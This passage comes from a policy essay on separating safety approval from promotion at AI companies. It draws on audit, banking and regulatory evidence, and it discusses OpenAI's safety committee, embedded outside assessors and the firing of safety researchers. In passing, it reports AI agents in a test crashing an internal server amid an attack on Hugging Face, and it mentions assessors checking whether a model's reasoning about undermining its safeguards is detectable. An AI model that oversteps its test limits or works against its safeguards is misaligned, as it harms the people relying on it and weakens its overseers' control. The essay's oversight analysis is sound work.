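4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but when engineers checked a sample of those factories, 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

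About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when their readings are capped. The effect on honesty is therefore much better established than the effect on pollution. The factories also had a particular reason to respond, because Gujarat's regulator cut off electricity to some of the worst offenders.

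These auditors already worked for separate companies, and none had the job of promoting a factory. This separation did little good while the factory could choose an auditor known to be lenient. An outside evaluator that an AI company selects and pays is in a similar position, although it may care more about its reputation than a cheap audit firm does. Its work would also be harder to check than a chimney reading.

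Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts not to work on their own. For example, a central pool would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

### A second opinion on risky mortgages

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers earned more when they lent more, and could approve safe-looking applications themselves. Riskier applications also needed approval from a risk manager, who earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted.

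According to Berg's 2014 draft, from May 2009 a loan officer at the bank could approve a loan worth 90% to 100% of the home's value without a risk manager if the borrower was rated 5. If the borrower was rated 6, which is slightly worse, a risk manager also had to approve the loan. Within two years, 2.5% of the borrowers rated 6 had defaulted, compared with 4.4% of those rated 5, even though borrowers with the worse rating would be expected to default a little more often. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults from one rating to the next, Berg estimated that involving a risk manager cut defaults by more than half.

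Something else might have changed at the same rating, so Berg also looked at loans that had not needed a risk manager until the bank tightened its rules in May 2009. Defaults dropped sharply that month on these loans but not on others. Loan officers could also have cheated by changing an applicant's details until the system no longer required a second opinion. The bank had kept the details they first entered, and using those, Berg estimated a reduction of 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.3.

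The reason the risk managers made such a difference is less clear. DeYoung (2014), in *Session on “Risk Management”*, called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them. The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. In slides for a talk, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely defeated a candidate, because people proposed better candidates when they knew someone would argue against them. If loan officers likewise stopped submitting their weakest cases, the risk managers prevented many bad loans without seeing the applications.

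Berg did not compare the risk managers with a second loan officer who was also rewarded for lending, so some of the benefit might come from having any second reader. Risk managers helped experienced loan officers about as much as inexperienced ones, which is some evidence against the idea that they helped just because they knew the work better.

### Why two advocates can do better than one neutral reviewer

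Berg explained the result with a theory from *Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. They asked whether an organisation should have one person look for evidence on both sides of a decision or give each side to a different person.

Suppose an AI company wants to know the reasons for launching a model and the reasons for delaying it. Each search takes the searcher effort *K* and has a 40% chance of finding solid evidence. The company cannot tell how hard anyone searched, so it can base rewards only on the decision that follows. If the searches produce evidence on one side only, the company launches or delays accordingly. If they produce evidence on both sides or neither, it runs a small trial release.

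If one reviewer does both searches, the company can pay a reward whenever the evidence settles the matter. A reviewer who searches only one side earns the reward 40% of the time. Searching both sides raises this only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence from the second search sometimes cancels out evidence from the first. To make those extra 8 percentage points worth the effort, the reward must be at least *K*/0.08, or 12.5*K*, so the company pays at least 6*K* on average. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would not raise the reviewer's chance of earning the reward, so no reward would be large enough to make it worthwhile.

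Now suppose two people search, and each earns a reward only when their own side wins. Each wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a reward of about 4.2*K* is enough. The company pays each person *K* on average, or 2*K* in total, a third of what the single reviewer cost. Using two people also avoids the problem that a single reviewer who finds evidence on both sides earns more by hiding half of it.

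The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why telling a safety lead to be balanced may not produce a balanced search. The debaters described earlier came to believe the side they argued for. Such bias does less damage when someone else argues the opposite side and a third person decides.

The theory assumes that the third person is neutral. At an AI company, the final decision often belongs to a chief executive who also promotes the product, which is like a trial where one side's lawyer is also the judge. The bank did not fit the theory exactly either. Its risk managers made the final decision, so they could block a proposal as well as argue against it.

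### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

The mortgage study covered small decisions at one bank. Two other studies looked at chief risk officers, the executives responsible for risk across a whole bank, and compared how banks did when the financial crisis arrived in 2007. These studies are weaker evidence because the banks chose their own arrangements.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large American banking groups on the strength of their risk management. The score covered whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had worked in finance. Groups that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less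 on their worst days.

A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, in which case the risk officer might deserve little credit for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banking groups that suffered most in a 1998 crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, which may reflect a lasting taste for risk. The link between stronger risk management and lower risk remained when the researchers compared each group with itself over time, so a fixed culture can't explain it. But a bank that suddenly became more cautious might still have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time.

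The score did not include who the risk officer reported to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined this in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, using the 2006 arrangements of about 85 large American banks. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the other banks. Most of the other risk-management arrangements they studied made no clear difference.

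This is the most direct evidence on reporting lines in any of these fields, but it comes from a small group of banks in a single crisis. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good way to rule out hidden differences between the banks. They also found that banks with more independent boards did no better, and by some measures did worse. They thought boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time. A risk officer who reports to such a board avoids the chief executive's pressure but doesn't gain much support.

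### Two agencies that the US government split

Governments have tried separation on a much larger scale. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s, critics, including some government scientists, were accusing it of playing down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in a 1974 law. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and development.

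In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the accident and found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. This is not very surprising, because many of its staff had come from the old agency. Four years under a new name and a new law had not been enough to change how the regulators worked. But the accident does not show that the split was useless, since nobody knows how the undivided agency would have performed.

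The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. A month later the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

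The case for this split is easy to make. The agency brought in billions of dollars a year, which politicians noticed, but there was no comparable figure for a safe year on the rigs. This is the multitask problem described earlier, with a whole agency instead of one worker. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that safety had suffered because of the pursuit of revenue.

Christopher Carrigan doubts this explanation in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), arguing that the agency's conduct reflected what elected politicians wanted. Congress and presidents of both parties had supported more offshore drilling for decades, and an agency responsible only for safety would have answered to the same politicians and depended on them for its budget. The presidential commission's findings partly support him. The commission reported that the agency's money and expertise had not kept up as companies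 drilled in deeper water, and more inspectors could have helped whether or not the agency also collected revenue.

Before the split, the agency had also kept much of its revenue work separate from its offshore regulation. Its best-known scandal, in 2008, involved staff in Colorado who sold the government's share of the oil and had accepted gifts from oil companies. These staff did not inspect rigs, although investigators later found that some inspectors in Louisiana had taken gifts too. Splitting the agency did not quickly fix the weaknesses in enforcement. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau still had long-standing problems with its investigations and enforcement.

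Carrigan's argument seems to explain well why splitting an agency may disappoint. It is a less convincing reason to think that a dual mission does no harm, because the harmful political pressure for oil could work partly through the officials whose job was to lease more seabed. Two agencies with no comparison group are not enough to settle this. Both splits also followed public controversies that would probably have led to stricter regulation anyway.

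### What a reviewer gains by staying close to the product

A reviewer who works alongside the engineers can hear about a problem months before launch, when fixing it may take an afternoon. Nobody has announced a launch date yet, so asking for the fix upsets nobody. In the blocking rule, this reviewer's personal cost of objecting (*c*) is close to zero. An independent reviewer who first sees the model a week before launch must ask for the same fix when everyone least wants to hear it. Working closely with the engineers can therefore reduce the conflict between the two jobs, since a problem fixed in training never becomes a reason to block.

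A reviewer who works closely with engineers also knows more, because engineers mention oddities over lunch that they would not put in a formal report, such as a safeguard that sometimes stops working in long conversations. Engineers are also more likely to take advice from someone who understands the product and has helped them before. This fits the earlier evidence that companies had fewer breaches after they brought lawyers into top management. OpenAI's merger of safety and research could similarly let safety staff see new models earlier.

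*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a question will usually accept the proposal of a subordinate who knows more. Likewise, a safety reviewer may have the formal power to block any launch, but if the reviewer sees only the product team's summary, the product team has most of the real authority.

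Separating the two jobs can fail even when it makes reviewers more willing to object, because they may find fewer faults. Suppose a reviewer inside the product team finds 80% of serious faults but acts on only 60% of those because of pressure and attachment to the product. That reviewer stops 48% of serious faults. An independent reviewer who finds 50% and acts on 95% of those stops 47.5%, about the same. If the independent reviewer found only 40%, they would stop 38%. These figures are invented, and no study has measured both the share of faults that reviewers of AI launches find and the share they act on.

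In Aghion and Tirole's model, reviewers who become too involved can also discourage engineers from looking for safety fixes. Suppose engineers put effort *e* into finding their own fixes, which lowers their payoff by *e*²/2, and gain *b* if the company uses their fix. With probability *E*, the reviewer knows enough to impose a different one. The engineers then choose *e* = (1 − *E*) × *b*. With *b* at 0.8, raising *E* from 0.25 to 0.75 cuts their effort from 0.6 to 0.2. In practice, engineers may stop looking for problems if they expect the reviewer to find and fix everything.

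Distance also affects what people tell the reviewer. Berg cites a study by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to internal controls by inflating the parts of their assessments that were hard to verify. A product team that sees the reviewer as an opponent could do the same, for example by describing every strange result as a known quirk of the test.

The mortgage bank had found a partial solution. Its risk managers worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers, but each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, who could learn over time whose judgement to trust. The two discussed individual cases by phone and email, so separating their incentives did not require cutting off contact between them.

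### When separate reviewers block too much

People rarely thank a safety reviewer for a useful product but will certainly blame one for a disaster, so a reviewer with no stake in a launch may give too little weight to its benefits. In the first section's example, where serious harm counts as a loss of 20 and the launch is worth 1, an unbiased reviewer would block the launch if the risk of harm were above 5%. A reviewer who gave the launch's value only a fifth of its proper weight would block it at any risk above 1%. At a 3% risk, the expected harm is 0.6, so this reviewer would block a launch with a net benefit of 0.4.

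Aebi and colleagues describe how, in the boom before 2007, a strong risk officer might have held a bank's profits below those of its rivals, and investors might have marked down its shares. But Ellul and Yerramilli found that in normal years, banking groups with stronger risk management had share returns that were neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

We can use the mortgage study to roughly estimate how many good cases a useful reviewer turns away. Berg calculates in the draft that the rejected loans would have defaulted at twice the average rate. The average was 5% over two years, so the rate for rejected loans would have been 10%. (The draft gives 15%, which does not follow from its own formula.) About nine in ten of the rejected borrowers would therefore not have defaulted in that time.

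The bank was probably still right to reject them as a group. It expected to recover about 69% of such a loan after a default, so defaults of 5% a year would have cost it about 1.5% of the money lent, more than its profit margin of about 1%. But the margin for error is small, and the calculation leaves out what the rejected families lost. When serious harm is rare, even a good gatekeeper for AI launches will block many models that would have been safe, and will look overcautious to anyone who considers only those models.

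The bank limited excessive caution through an understanding that risk managers would approve a certain share of applications. That can work when there are thousands of mortgages to average over. Such a target would be dangerous at an AI company with five launches a year, because three of the five models might be unsafe.

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission say that it became overcautious once it no longer had to promote nuclear energy, and blame it for how few reactors the United States has built since the 1970s. Utilities had other reasons to stop ordering reactors, including cost overruns, high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. Still, Congress seems to have accepted part of the complaint. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits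 of nuclear energy. Congress did not give the commission back the job of promoting nuclear energy.

The delay and expense of separation seem easier to bear. The bank's risk managers usually decided within a day or two. Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost of the new audit system at about $1,300 per factory, including pollution controls, and the benefit at about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. A company that must hire a second expert in biological weapons to check the first would pay much more, and might not find one.

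### Which parts of separation have evidence of their own

The evidence is strongest for changing how reviewers are paid. When the accuracy bonus began in Gujarat, the pollution that auditors reported at factories in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other factories stayed level. The bonus started everywhere at once, so something else might have caused the rise, but the timing is suggestive. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do loan officers' incentives lead to lax lending standards?*, found the reverse effect at a bank, where defaults rose by 28% when it began paying loan officers by volume. The study of lawyers' shares points the same way. None of this shows that a fixed salary is best, since the auditors in Gujarat seem to have improved further when they could earn more for being accurate.

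The evidence on who selects the reviewer is mostly indirect. Random assignment was central to the Gujarat experiment, but nobody tested it alone. The state adopted it in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and auditors there now also receive a fee set in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid. If some states let factories pay their randomly assigned auditors directly, researchers could find out how much random assignment achieves without a change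 in payment.

The comparison of about 85 banks and Boeing's partly successful reform both support having approvers report to someone other than the executive who needs the approval. Neither shows how much difference this change makes by itself.

The strongest single study supporting a second review is the one on mortgages. Some other evidence supports it too. In Gujarat, audit firms whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at factories outside the new system, probably because they expected checks there too. Duflo and colleagues also cite research by Griffin and Tang on a credit-rating agency where one team dealt with the business side and another monitored ratings afterwards. The monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately, and the gap between the teams' judgements helped to predict later downgrades.

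None of these studies tested taking promotional work away from reviewers while keeping their pay, selection and reporting line the same. The closest evidence on that change is still the experiments on people who argued for an assigned side.

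## How an AI company could separate approval from promotion

An AI company could keep most of its safety engineers inside its product teams, where they hear about problems early, but give them no vote on releases. The engineers would test each model during training and fix what they could. A separate group of reviewers would run the final tests and decide whether the company may release the model.

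If the reviewers blocked a launch, the chief executive could not override them without a written decision from a board committee. The chief executive could still hold back a model that the reviewers had approved. The design removes only the chief executive's power to launch alone over the reviewers' objection, which is the most worrying power for a company's main promoter to hold.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole arrangement. Evidence from other fields supports most of its parts, but a determined executive could get around any one of them.

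### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, describes how AI developers could do the same. Research and product teams are the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance staff are the second line and advise the first, as well as challenging its decisions. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the other two are working and report to the board.

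In the design above, engineers on product teams belong to the first line and the reviewers to the second. In the usual model, both lines are part of management, so a chief executive can overrule the second. Making the reviewers answer to a board committee gives them more independence, but it could lead executives to feel that safety is someone else's job. One remedy is to make the head of product sign the case for launching.

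The company would still need internal auditors, because independent reviewers can be careless too. An auditor could pick a few past launches, compare the raw test results with what the reviewers told the committee, and ask the reviewers in private whether anyone had pressed them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett adds that auditors could hear from whistleblowers. He also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on how good the auditors are. The last limit may matter most at an AI company, because few auditors can tell a thorough test of a model from a weak one.

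### Whom the reviewers answer to, and how the company pays them

The board committee would hire the head of the review group, set the group's pay and approve its budget. This addresses the problem of reviewers and promoters sharing a boss who needs the launch. The comparison of banks' risk officers supports this change, as does Boeing's partly successful reform.

Executives could get around the new reporting line by controlling what the reviewers need. If reviewers must ask the product division for computing time, they can run only the tests that the division allows. A reviewer who hopes to move to a product team next year also has a reason to please its manager now. The committee could guarantee reviewers a minimum amount of computing time and make review a long-term career with its own senior posts.

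Reviewers would earn a salary with no bonus for launches, revenue or shipping dates. The studies of company lawyers and of Gujarat's pollution auditors support this more strongly than they support any other part of the design. A company could most easily evade this rule by paying a company-wide bonus that depends on sales but isn't called a launch target.

Shares are harder to deal with because AI companies use them to attract staff and most experienced reviewers will already own some. The company could pay reviewers in cash from the day they join the group and buy back their existing shares at a price it sets in advance. This would be expensive, and some good candidates would refuse the job because a rival would offer them shares.

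An accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat would be hard to copy, because nobody finds out whether a blocked model would have caused harm. The committee could instead base rewards on things others can check, such as whether a reviewer's report matches the raw results and whether later testers find serious faults the reviewer missed.

### Explaining without selling

Gatekeepers could explain their findings but not promote the product. They could publish test results, answer technical questions and testify to legislators, and they would stay out of launch events, advertisements and sales calls. The main evidence for this rule comes from the experiments on people who argued for an assigned side, which suggest that doing so has a modest effect on judgement.

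A company could get around the rule by calling a sales meeting a technical briefing. To prevent this, reviewers could answer customers' questions in writing and post each answer where every customer can read it. The marketing team could also quote the reviewers selectively, so the company should let it use a finding only with the limits the reviewers attached.

Engineers on the product teams could present the safety work at a launch, so the company would not have to lose its best speakers. Presenting might make these engineers too optimistic about their own tests, which is one reason to have a separate group run the final tests.

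The Institute of Internal Auditors allows auditors to hold second roles, with safeguards. Under its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), if a chief auditor has a lasting second role, the safeguards must be written into the audit charter, and someone else must audit the area that role covers, such as an outside firm that reports to the board. Auditors also count as compromised if they check an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Under that rule, a safety engineer who moved from a product team to the review group could not judge the team's models for a year. At the pace AI companies now release models, this could rule the engineer out of several launches.

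The US health department's inspector general is stricter about particular jobs. Its nonbinding *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) advises that a compliance officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, or have any responsibility for billing. Billing resembles promotion at an AI company because it is where a hospital is most likely to break the rules for profit. The guidance lets the officer report to the chief executive if the officer can also go directly to the board.

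For promotional work, a ban like the health department's seems better than safeguards, because anyone can see whether a reviewer appeared on stage, but only an insider could judge whether the safeguards had worked. Both documents record professional opinion, so neither is evidence that its rule reduces misconduct.

### Criteria, findings and overrides

Before final testing starts, the reviewers would write down what the model must achieve, how many tests they will run, and what will happen if the result is unclear. This stops anyone from lowering the standard to fit the result, much as the charter of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee does. The rule for unclear results is the easiest to forget, but without it, whoever has the most influence at the time will decide those cases.

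Executives could still choose weak criteria at the start or change them later for a plausible reason. Sometimes the reason will be good, for example if a new kind of attack appears during testing. The company could allow the criteria to be tightened at any time, and treat any loosening after testing begins as an override.

The reviewers' written findings would go to the chief executive and the committee at the same time. Managers could attach a reply but could not edit the text. At Google, people still dispute whether the leaders who approved Bard knew that reviewers wanted to block it. Under this rule, those leaders would have received the original recommendation. A manager could still pressure reviewers before they write the first draft, or ask for bad news by phone. Keeping the raw results and a list of every test attempted would help an auditor notice when a mild report followed an alarming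 result.

Some findings would be dangerous to circulate, such as a method for getting weapons advice from the model. The company could remove them from the version most staff see, but the committee would get the full version.

The company would also log every override, with the reasons and the name of whoever requested it. The log would make someone responsible for the decision, although no study described here has tested whether this alone changes behaviour. If the log covered only formal overrides, executives could keep it empty by persuading reviewers to withdraw their objections, so it should also record each request for more time and its outcome. Approving a launch on condition that the team fixes a problem by June is also a way to override an objection, unless someone checks in June that the problem has been fixed.

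### How independent OpenAI's board committee is

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the nearest existing body to the board committee in this design. It has four members, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Kolter, the chair, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not on the board of the business the nonprofit controls, though he can attend that board's meetings and see the safety information it receives. Altman left the committee in 2024.

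The other three members sit on OpenAI's board, which overlaps almost entirely with the nonprofit's. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was the only director in September 2026 who served the nonprofit alone. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to have a second such director within a year, by late October, and it had not named one. The directors of both boards also have a dual role, because they are supposed to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide about safety but must consider them in the rest of their work.

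OpenAI had meanwhile given seats on both boards to two people who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer might lose something if a release is delayed, but also has reason to want a model that behaves reliably.

The committee's formal powers look strong, but their limits are unclear. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had published neither the board document defining the committee's authority nor its interpretation of "safety and security". The Not For Private Gain update on the agreements noted that the duty to put the mission first covers everything the committee's members do, but not explicitly other decisions where money matters, such as lobbying.

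The committee also depends on others to keep it informed. In 2024 OpenAI promised it regular reports on technical assessments and regular contact with safety staff. OpenAI had much to report in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026, its responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain, which compiled this account from OpenAI's disclosures, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee.

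A committee with even three or four staff of its own could have asked why the test was still running. Reviewers who reported directly to the committee would not have needed an executive's permission to raise the matter.

### Who pays, selects and edits outside assessors

Outsiders who work inside the company could give the board a second source of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

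Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September 2026, and in November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. OpenAI says it had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the new assessors can also see some training records and internal tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a few models and selected internal tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

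Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies it with computing power, equipment and desks. This avoids the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, so Transluce still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor has a large potential conflict of interest if the company it assesses might buy it, although turning down such an offer suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

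OpenAI selected all four organisations and must approve each member of Transluce's team, whom it can screen for conflicts of interest and security problems. The protocols OpenAI announced for the pilot also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These matter because AI safety is a small field. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before working at OpenAI. A cooling-off period would be most useful if it stopped assessors from joining the company soon after judging it. The auditors' 12 months could be a starting point.

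Lawyers have seen similar problems with the outside firms that advise companies on compliance. Shapira and Eckstein (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argue that the executives who hire these firms may not want them to look too closely. The executives get "plausible deniability" at the shareholders' expense. Courts rarely correct this, because people suing an adviser must show bad faith, and the documents that might prove it are inside the company. The argument rests more on law and incentives than on measurement, but it is a reason for the board committee, rather than the executives, to select and pay assessors. Shapira and Eckstein also want regulators to give companies credit for using outside experts only if those experts face liability or at least work transparently.

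OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow redactions of confidential evidence but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo might therefore never be able to publish an engineer's remark that a safeguard sometimes fails. Both groups can say when such restrictions affected their conclusions.

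*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but a delay can also keep bad news from the public until after the launch. Transluce's terms address this well, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings in full. Under the design proposed here, the committee would receive findings immediately, even if publication were delayed.

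Critics doubt that the assessors have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained in early December that OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training".

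Narrow access does less damage if the assessors test a specific claim. Apollo Research proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors try to confirm or refute the developer's own safety claims. One claim in Apollo's pilot project, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), concerns whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its safeguards. An assessor who lacks the records to test a claim can then report it as untested. Apollo also warned that such work may achieve little if it has little influence on decisions. The assessors check the people who approve launches, but the published terms do not give the assessors a vote. A company could give their findings more weight by requiring the committee to read them before it permits an override.

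### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

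Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter says he tried to follow company policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni was discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other organisations. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. She says she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

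Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share information the company considers secret while believing the job requires it, especially when the rules are changing. Outsiders cannot decide between the accounts without seeing the messages and the policies that applied that week. There is also no evidence in either account that the three had a vote on any launch, so we cannot learn from this case whether OpenAI would fire someone with that power for blocking one.

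It does show why protection is hard to design. OpenAI's staff handle secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, so the company must be able to remove someone who leaks them. But a reviewer who asks an outside expert about a worrying result may also have to discuss sensitive information. If the rules on such discussions are vague, a company can find a breach whenever it wants to, and staff who see colleagues lose their jobs may stop consulting outside experts. The researchers said they feared this had already begun.

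OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* has sections on not retaliating against people who raise concerns and on reporting outside the company. Even with such a policy, if the company fires someone who raised concerns and gives a different reason, somebody still has to judge what the real reason was.

Under this design, the company could suspend a reviewer's access at once but could not dismiss the reviewer until the board committee had seen the evidence and heard both sides. European banking law already requires the board to approve the removal of a bank's head of risk, and Europe's data protection law forbids companies from dismissing or penalising a data protection officer for doing the job. These laws protect people in specific posts, so an AI company would have to decide how junior a reviewer its own rule would protect. A rule that covered only the head of the review group would not have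 given the three researchers a hearing, though all three would have benefited from one.

A manager who cannot fire a reviewer might instead abolish the post, cut off access to useful information or decline to renew the reviewer's contract. The committee would have to treat each of these as a dismissal. Fixed, non-renewable terms would take the renewal decision away from managers, but the company would also lose good reviewers when their terms ended.

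### What European and Californian rules require

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring separation. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring how well the company manages them, and assuring the board that all this works. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development.

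The role of Vice President of Research and Safety at OpenAI combines the two kinds of work that the Code separates, but it may still be compatible with the Code if a different executive does the monitoring.

The Code does not stop a chief executive from deciding whether to release a model while also promoting it, and its examples of conflicting work do not include marketing. It encourages companies to design incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, but it does not ban pay that depends on launches.

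California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act leaves even more to the company. It requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices but does not specify who should approve a launch. Because companies must follow the frameworks they publish, they have a reason to promise little. Not For Private Gain complained that the framework OpenAI wrote to meet the law is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside input. OpenAI says the older document sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

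A company serious about separating approval from promotion could put its release procedure in the framework that California can enforce. If an executive then quietly bypassed the reviewers, the company could be fined.

The Californian law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Most of the dangers it covers are catastrophic, which the law defines as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in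 damage from a single incident. A reviewer who objected to a model that gave bad medical advice might have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### A company too small for two teams

A start-up with 12 employees may have one safety engineer, who also talks to customers because nobody else understands the tests. In its guidance, the health department accounts for this problem by letting a small clinic name one person as its compliance contact. It asks only that the person stay out of billing where possible.

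The start-up could let the engineer keep both jobs but take away the deciding vote. Before testing, the engineer and the founder would agree on the release criteria and send them to an outside reviewer. The engineer would run the tests and send the reviewer the raw results. For a flat fee, the reviewer would repeat a random sample of the tests and say whether the model had met the criteria. If the founder launched anyway, the reviewer would tell the company's directors.

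The weakness is that the founder may choose the reviewer. A founder who can replace a strict reviewer next time has much the same power as the factories in Gujarat had. Several start-ups could pay into a pool that assigned reviewers at random. Two start-ups could also review each other without charge, but each might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment, and neither would want to show its product to a rival. Many small companies build on a larger developer's model, so the reviewer could focus on what the company had added, such as permission to send payments.

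### One launch under both designs

Suppose a larger company tests a new model with 500 requests for dangerous help. It wants the model to comply less than 1% of the time. The model gives three dangerous answers, a rate of 0.6%, but the sample is too small to be sure that the true rate is below 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could be as high as about 1.5%.

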